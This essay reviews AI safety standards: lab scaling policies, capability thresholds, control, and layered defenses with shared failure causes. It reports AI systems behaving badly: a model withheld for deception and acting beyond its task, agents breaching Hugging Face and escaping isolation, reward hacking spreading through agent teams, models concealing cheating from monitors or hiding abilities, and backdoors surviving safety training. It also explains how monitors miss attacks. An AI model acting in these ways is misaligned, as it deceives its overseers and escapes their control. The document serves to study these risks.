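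These requirements resemble aviation's rules for software more than its target for catastrophic failures. They prescribe careful work and let several people stop a run, but leave the leaders to judge how much risk is acceptable. A later OpenAI proposal has a similar gap. It would require all leading developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding agreed limits, but, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it doesn't settle how a developer would pass this check.

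### When the case becomes paperwork

A company can complete a safety case without learning anything about the danger. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers. The people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for some 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

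*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the related complaint that AI researchers have mostly presented alignment safety cases as justifications that a developer writes once a system is ready for use. In aviation and similar industries, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life to find hazards and reduce them. A team that starts writing after the model is built has a strong incentive to look for evidence that supports releasing it.

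OpenAI's guidelines partly address this complaint, because the team has to make its case before the run continues, while it can still change the plan. The dissenting report also gives someone the explicit job of doubting the conclusion. But the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes all work for a company that wants the model, and a dissenter who fears for their job may not look very hard for flaws.

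That fear became a practical concern in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied knowingly breaking the company's rules and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to let employees raise concerns inside and outside the company. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, but dissenting reports are of little use if the people writing them are afraid to say what they think.

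Outside auditors are the better protection, since their jobs do not depend on the training run. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's work with assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which began in November. The rules for this work cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors with enough access could discover that a monitor misses attacks or that a team has ignored an alert. They could not supply evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce, such as proof that a model did not hold back during training. They could only insist that the safety case show that this evidence is missing, and that the leaders with vetoes see this.

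## Evaluations, capability thresholds and control

Buhl and colleagues tried to show that a slightly superhuman agent would be honest, but had to leave part of the argument incomplete. A developer with a much weaker model can make the simpler case that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it or its users tried. The developer then doesn't need to show that the model is aligned. AI companies built their safety policies on this idea. They test models for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold.

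The success standard therefore depends on what the agent can do. If the invoice-paying agent loses track of its work after ten minutes, it cannot carry out a fraud that takes a week to set up, whatever its training taught it to want. The company needs evidence about the agent's motives, or better protection against it, only once the agent can manage longer plans. Ability is easier to test than motive, but the standard works only if someone notices in time that the agent has gained that ability.

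### The promises of 2023

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not have the safeguards ready before its models reached the next level. The 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

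OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. It limited both development and release based on a model's level of risk, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that OpenAI said at the time it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk.

Such promises work only if the tests give some warning, since a company that discovers a dangerous ability after training has already built the dangerous model. Anthropic's early policy therefore included a buffer measured in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both gives a ninefold increase. If a company tests its models after every fourfold increase and can show that a sixfold increase would still leave them below the threshold, it can safely train until the next test, with some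 room for error.

According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods. It had relied on rough predictions instead. Anthropic removed the sixfold figure from the new version of the policy.

### What the companies had to measure

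The thresholds gave researchers a list of abilities to test for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, has four, each with an argument that developers across the industry should be able to make once a model crosses it:

| Ability | What the developer should then show |
|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
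| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same, even for well-funded teams |
| Sabotaging important work, for a model with wide access and some skill at subterfuge | The model will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large research teams, including AI research | Neither leading states nor the company's own staff can use the model to cause a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

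Testing for these abilities requires elicitation, which means using methods that draw out a model's best performance. Researchers can let the model reason in writing before it answers, or have it try many times and keep the best attempt. A model that solves a task in 5 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out these basic techniques, although it thought there was little risk that it had badly underestimated its models.

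Tests of a model's tendencies matter more as its abilities grow. Under Anthropic's threshold for sabotage, a developer can at first rely mainly on evidence of what the model can't do. As inability becomes harder to show, the developer also needs evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive or sabotage people. Anthropic was close to this point in February 2026. It judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

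Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) went further in the same direction. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if it had. The report is close to a safety case, in which the models' limited abilities are only one of several reasons for confidence.

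A company that grades its own models has an interest in the result, so the standard also created work for outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR (2026) had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a competition to train a small language model quickly. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, such as the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

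The terms of such reviews affect how much the public can learn from them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing. METR later got much more access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore had to take much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions on trust.

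### At least, not at most

MIRI's paper on evaluations points out that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, a problem that better access would not solve. A model that breaks into a test system clearly has that ability, but one that fails may not lack it. The testers may have prompted it badly or withheld a tool that users will later supply, or the model may have recognized the test and held back. Even if the model does lack the ability, further training might add it.

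Under the conditional standard, a developer who wants to do without stronger safeguards has to show that the model cannot do something dangerous, and even many failed attempts are only indirect evidence of that. The 3/n bound from the previous section doesn't help much, because it limits only how often the model succeeds when testers ask in a particular way, and someone else may find a better way to ask.

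Developers have a reasonable way to test for misuse. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has called for testers to match the effort the company expects from real adversaries. If a team of specialists can't get dangerous help from a model in several weeks, an amateur with less time and money probably can't either. MIRI's paper accepts that evaluations can assess some misuse risks if the evaluators try hard enough.

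This answer doesn't cover a model that hides what it can do, because testers are then working against the model rather than standing in for its users. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that models may hide abilities and may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Both could be true of the same model, and tests of its abilities and tendencies would then mislead in the same direction.

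Even an honest model can become too capable for the tests to measure. Developers learn most from a benchmark when the model passes some tasks and fails others. Once it passes nearly all of them, they know only that its ability lies somewhere above the hardest task. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy by February 2026. To decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Sixteen opinions from inside the company are a weak basis for a public commitment, even though the employees presumably knew the job better than any benchmark designer did. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research have also become harder to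 measure.

As the tests became less useful, Anthropic changed their purpose. In its first policy, it named tests in advance. In the 2024 version, it instead required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also downgraded one threshold, the ability to survive and spread without human help, to a "checkpoint" that prompted closer study. It had concluded that this ability, at the level it first set, didn't require stronger safeguards.

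These revisions may well have been improvements, since a policy written in 2023 was bound to contain mistakes. But a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it has made only a weak commitment, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether the change corrects a mistake or just suits the company.

### OpenAI reaches a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April, concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for reducing those risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon afterward, welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but argued that the framework was not much of a commitment because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

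In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. In August, early tests of an upcoming model, Astra, suggested that it might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and monitored all of the model's work as an agent.

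The developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, and safeguards are required if the evidence is unclear. This is the right rule when a test can establish only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework and adopt a broader approach. The reasons were Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company's monitoring did not cover the model responsible because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

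The case shows a weakness in any policy that makes safeguards depend on measured ability. If the measurement is too low, the company omits every safeguard that depends on it, which is a common-cause failure. OpenAI responded by relying less on the measurement. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model, using about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

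### A model that failed on its behavior

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model tended to behave. It had planned the release for October 2026. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement over the model's predecessor, especially in handling tasks without human help. OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions.

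OpenAI decided that the model's behavior was reason enough to withhold it, though under a purely conditional standard it could have responded by adding safeguards around the model. The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can change a company's plans even when a valuable product is nearly ready, but weaker evidence that the tests would catch a more dangerous model, which might be better at deception.

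### Anthropic meets its threshold by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models.

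Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

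On November 9, 2026, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

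The policy allows for this, since Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling for the threshold to count as met. Including expected doublings makes sense because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research that sped it up is already finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time, and is the more cautious choice if the forecast might be right.

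But an unpublished forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test, which they can repeat. Zinner notes that the filing leaves out which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects and when it expects it. METR was not free to share the forecasts it had seen. A company could also use the same freedom to delay, by forecasting that a doubling was still some way off.

### What falls due now

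Meeting the threshold had fewer consequences in November than it would have a year earlier. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to keep its own models' risks acceptably low regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry from those it plans to adopt whatever others do, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations "unilaterally".

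At the threshold for AI research, Anthropic's own plans include recording all critical AI development, using AI to search the records for problems, and running ambitious security projects. It also plans to improve its alignment assessments and publish the findings, subject to outside review. It promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if the competitors that will soon have one demonstrably have strong safety measures and Anthropic needs to catch up. It says it may also pause in other situations, but doesn't promise to.

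Fortune reported that OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025, when it said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released one like it. Both companies thus added a condition about rivals to a standard that had originally depended only on what the model could do. Their reasoning has some force, because one company's pause doesn't protect anyone from a rival's model. But the added condition means that companies may not strengthen their safeguards when several of them develop models with dangerous abilities at about the same time, which is when people would need those safeguards most.

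In November, OpenAI proposed shared limits to try to remove that exception. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI would judge when a model reaches a limit partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. The first check would then assess how well people can monitor the model. Perplexity might be easier to compare between companies than the results of dangerous-capability tests, but it does not directly measure what a model could do to a power grid or a laboratory.

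### Control without trust

Control researchers apply the conditional standard to a model together with its safeguards, which have to prevent a catastrophe even if the model is trying to cause one. They therefore don't have to detect deceptive alignment, though they still need to know roughly how capable the model is. The approach suits models of limited ability, because the safeguards only have to withstand that model and people can still judge most of its work. It also shifted research effort from shaping models' goals to restricting their access, monitoring their actions and checking their output. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage reflects this change, as the company suggests restricted access, code review and monitoring alongside evidence that a model is not inclined to deceive.

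The usual objection to control is that it gains time without solving alignment. A safeguard that works on one model may fail on a more capable successor, and controlling the first does nothing to make the second trustworthy. Supporters of control largely accept this, but they hope to use the time, and the labor of the controlled models, to make progress on alignment. That plan works only if people can recognize sabotaged or merely poor alignment research, which is the difficulty Buhl and colleagues faced with their research agent. It also requires enough time between the first models that can do useful alignment research and the first that nobody can control.

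## Defense in depth at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and OpenAI use several protections at once in case any one of them fails. One of these is control, which researchers design for models whose training has failed.

James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of this idea. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and each hole is a condition in which that protection fails. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. In the invoice example, a fraudulent invoice that fools both models and is too small to need approval would pass through three holes, but a clerk could still notice the payment during the bank's one-day hold.

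In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai contrast defense in depth with an older hope of finding one extremely dependable technique. They doubt that any technique can be dependable enough when failure would be catastrophic, partly because every technique relies on people and machines that make mistakes. Yudkowsky preferred one primary defense, but nobody has yet built the kind he wanted, and the companies are already training models.

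### Google DeepMind's two lines of defense

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that equals or beats 99 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, which developers could quickly put into practice when needed. They therefore favor methods that fit how companies already train models. They acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but consider it unclear whether those approaches would be ready in time. They recommend agent foundations and formal methods as longer-term bets.

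They also assumed that AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly while inputs such as computing power grow gradually. If so, the protections only have to handle models a few steps beyond today's, whereas ARC wants methods that would work whatever larger networks learn. Developers can also test each protection on one generation of models and fix it before the next.

Against misalignment, the first line of defense is training that tries to produce an aligned model. The second is a set of security measures that limit the damage if training fails. Google DeepMind's defenses against misuse have several layers too:

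| Threat | Layer | Purpose | What researchers need to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Amplified oversight | Help people judge work they could not judge alone, for example by having two copies of a model criticize each other's answers | How to correct for systematic human bias |
| Misalignment | Robust training | Make the model behave well in unfamiliar situations | Which situations to add to the training, especially ones that cause failures |
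| Misalignment | Access control and sandboxing | Treat the model as an untrusted insider with limited permissions | How to fit permissions to each task and harden the model's surroundings |
| Misalignment | Monitoring | Catch harmful actions and stop them | When a cheap monitor should pass a case to a more capable one |
| Misuse | Safety training | Teach the model to refuse harmful requests | How to make refusals survive jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around them |
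| Misuse | Capability suppression | Remove a dangerous ability altogether | How to do this at all without losing useful abilities |
| Misuse | Restricted access and protected weights | Keep dangerous abilities away from people who might abuse them | How staff can work on a model without being able to copy it |
| Misuse | Societal readiness | Use AI to strengthen outside defenses, such as critical software | How to repair flaws before attackers exploit them |

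Most of these problems are narrower than the ones MIRI or ARC took on. A researcher can improve a monitor without a theory of what goals are, and a company can add the monitor to the protections it already has. The layered standard favors this kind of work because it allows for methods that are useful but not reliable, which a standard of proof would exclude. If existing protections let through 10 percent of attacks, a new filter that stops 80 percent of those reduces the total to 2 percent.

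The value of interpretability research depends heavily on the standard of success. Shah and colleagues hope interpretability will one day expose models that only pretend to be aligned, and show whether a model's explanation of an answer matches its actual reasoning. In 2025 they judged the field too young for either use. Dung and Mai report that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and one of Shah's co-authors, argued that year that interpretability is best thought of as one layer in a larger defense. To prove a model harmless, an interpretability tool would have to find every hidden goal, but as one layer it could miss half the deceptive models and still be useful if it caught some that the behavioral tests missed.

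### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* puts the principle in one sentence: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* applied it to a model's whole life, from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed account of the four layers:

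- **Alignment** is meant to make the model behave as its developers intend. Researchers test for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replay records of employees' coding sessions to see how a new model tends to act.
- **Security and isolation** limit the files, tools and networks a model can reach. During research, OpenAI places a sandbox inside a virtual machine inside a network with no internet access. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out, so that engineers can find the gaps.
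- **Blocking safeguards** judge users' requests and the model's actions, and stop dangerous ones. Developers have to train classifiers to recognize, for instance, an attempt to make a biological weapon.
- **Monitoring and response** should catch whatever the other layers miss. One research question is how to keep models easy to monitor. A model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

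OpenAI relies on different layers of defense at different stages. During training, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Employees then use the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Isolation then protects much less, and OpenAI relies on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users, combining information from several accounts.

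The company thus gives up much of one layer, isolation, just as the model gains access to more systems and people. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before each new stage. That review has to show that alignment has improved enough to make up for the lost isolation, and developers find this kind of claim the hardest to support.

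Monitoring is also layered. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes first, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, and then an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. The probes are a modest use of interpretability, of the sort Nanda had in mind. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI also began to monitor whole sequences of actions and turned the failures it saw into new tests. It found that models that improved on those tests behaved more safely in real use.

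At least once, one layer has detected a failure in another. 日本時事新聞 reports that in September 2026 an agent in training exploited a configuration error to get past the isolation and send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this, and OpenAI later added blocks in two independent layers. But in July, the monitoring had not covered the model that broke into Hugging Face.

### Ten layers and one shared cause

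Dung and Mai use a simple calculation to show both the appeal and the weakness of layers. Suppose a developer has ten protections, each of which fails 10 percent of the time, and harm occurs only if all ten fail together. If they fail independently, the probability of harm is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. Ten mediocre protections would do better than any single technique that anyone has proposed. But if each protection fails exactly when the others do, the probability is still 10 percent, and nine of the ten are useless.

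Real protections probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all the layers at once, and the rest are independent. The shared cause then strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. With n layers, the probability that all of them fail is

P = 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.09 / 0.99)ⁿ

The first term is the shared cause. The second is the chance that the shared cause does not strike but every layer fails anyway.

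| Layers | Fully independent | One-tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.82% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

With the shared cause, ten layers are no better than a single layer that fails 1 percent of the time, and the risk is 100 million times higher than if the layers failed independently. The last seven layers together reduce the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Making the shared cause half as common would cut the total risk almost in half. A developer who already has three or four decent layers should therefore spend the next year looking for shared causes of failure before building another layer.

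Even two monitors with entirely different weaknesses may protect less than two independent layers would, depending on how the developer connects them. Shah and colleagues suggest that a monitor that uses little compute should check everything and pass suspicious or unclear cases to a second monitor that uses more. Suppose the first monitor misses 10 percent of attacks and the second misses 1 percent of those it checks. If both checked everything and failed independently, only 0.1 percent of attacks would get past both. But the second monitor never receives the attacks that the first one misses, so the total missed is 10 percent plus 1 percent of the other 90, or 10.9 percent. The developer can lower this figure by having the first monitor flag more cases, but that causes more false alarms and uses more compute.

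### Which techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai asked which weaknesses today's alignment techniques share. They chose seven, all of which shape the model itself:

- **Human feedback** trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **AI feedback** has another model do the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.
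- **Debate** is the training method behind Buhl and colleagues' safety case.
- **Representation engineering** finds the internal patterns that go with concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split a hard task among weaker AIs, then trains a new model on the combined result.

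They compared these with seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the conditions need some explanation. "Collusion" means that AI systems cooperate against the people who rely on them to check one another. In "emergent misalignment", training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave in many other areas. "Hard-to-judge work" refers to tasks where checking an answer is about as difficult as producing it. In the table, "yes" means that the technique has the weakness:

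| Technique | High safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deceptive alignment | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard-to-judge work | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
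| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training take little money or effort to add to a current model, but they share nearly all their weaknesses because all three depend on the usual sequence of training steps and on the supervisor being able to recognize good work. This is awkward for an anytime approach, since companies prefer methods that fit their existing training process, and methods that rely on the same process tend to fail together.

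Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment that found a shared hole of this kind. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. Human feedback, training on examples of good behavior, and adversarial training all failed to remove it, so it would have been a serious mistake to count them as three independent layers.

The rest of the analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. A "yes" in their table means that a technique has some real chance of failing in that condition. The table does not show how often the condition arises, or whether two techniques with the same weakness would fail on the same occasion. It is also inconsistent with the text in places. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deceptive alignment or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both, which would give it four weaknesses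 instead of two. For Scientist AI, the table lists capability gains as unclear, but the text lists them as a weakness. One passage in the text lists early deception as representation engineering's only weakness, although the table and another passage add dangerous generalization.

These conflicts matter most for the recommendations. Dung and Mai favor Scientist AI and iterated amplification in principle because these techniques have the fewest weaknesses, but the case for iterated amplification is much weaker if the text, rather than the table, is right. They also recommend combining debate with representation engineering, because the table lists dangerous generalization as their only shared weakness. That combination relies on debate to expose deceptive models, and exploration hacking, which Buhl and colleagues could not rule out, might prevent debate from doing so.

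The finding about the three inexpensive techniques is better supported, because the table and text agree on it and the reason is easy to see. But it covers only the first line of defense. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, adversarial testing and similar protections. These work so differently that a flaw in human feedback, for example, does not open a network connection, and Dung and Mai expect them to be valuable in a layered defense because of that difference.

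### When the layers are AI agents

Companies increasingly ask AI agents to check other AI agents, since people cannot read everything a large team of agents produces. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on a mathematical problem about fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞. Two experiments from November 2026 suggest that many agents do not provide many independent checks.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. An agent could report the fault, submit correct code anyway, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared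 with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose three agents do the same job one after another for redundancy, and a single honest one is enough to expose the problem. If each cheats independently 7 percent of the time, all three will cheat about once in 2,900 jobs. If each can see the accepted work of those before it, all three will cheat with a probability of roughly 0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about once in 16 jobs. This is only an illustration, since the two rates come from somewhat different setups, but the shared record clearly gives the agents a common cause of failure.

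Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could learn from them. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there, 59 went on to cheat, although the record almost always labeled the cheat they saw as rejected. A developer who measured only the reviewer's accuracy would have missed this.

Warnings from honest agents helped more. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 teammates cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82 percent of agents still cheated. A message in the team chat worked, but a note in the shared record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

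Separating the agents also reduced repeat cheating. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the rate fell to 39 percent.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The choice of model can therefore matter more than how the team is arranged. But another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a model from OpenAI, so models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so it remains unclear how often cheating would start and spread by itself in a working company.

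Agents can also fail together without copying anything bad. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445.

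A single agent usually protected patients better than a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gaps were only 1 and 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a good result on one task did not guarantee a good result on another.

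Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in human bystanders. Each programmer worked on one part, and often nobody tested the complete program on real data. Even when agents noticed that the program would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it than an agent working alone. When the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. An AI model judged these behaviors from the transcripts, so its errors would affect this explanation. For the news task, the link between these behaviors and the gap was much weaker.

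Srinivasan and colleagues tried three kinds of review, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system: separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everything. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. For one model, this closed only part of the gap on the news task. The researchers tested only Claude models.

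The two parts of this remedy, a safety lead and written requirements, had different effects and worked well together. The safety lead made the team more likely to test and repair the program. The written requirements hardly changed those behaviors, and probably helped by making each programmer more cautious. Six kinds of review added little because they left responsibility as scattered as before.

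### Making the holes different

Defenders of layered safety can accept all this evidence. Layers that are only partly independent still reduce risk. In the ten-layer example, the shared cause kept the risk far above one in ten billion, but adding layers still cut it from 10 percent to 1 percent. Developers can also choose layers that fail for different reasons. Suppose an existing protection fails 10 percent of the time. Adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the old one does, would bring the combined risk to 5 percent. Adding one that fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the old one, would bring it to 2 percent. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that resembles what they already have.

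Some layers are designed to work differently from the others. The bank's one-day hold does not depend on the invoice's contents, so a hidden instruction cannot cancel it. OpenAI's Control Room, which shuts down research jobs, cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. The most capable research models also halt if the Control Room itself fails.

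Other layers stay independent only if developers take care to keep them so. Shah and colleagues want the people who attack a defense to be separate from those who built it, because a team that overlooks a flaw while building will tend to overlook it again while attacking. They also warn against using a monitor's verdicts to train the model it watches, because the model may learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it. This happened in a 2025 experiment that Vaid describes. Models under strong training pressure kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their written reasoning, so the developer's attempt to improve the first layer damaged the second. A misaligned AI monitor might also deliberately fail to report a misaligned model, and Shah and colleagues want any safety case for control to account for that.

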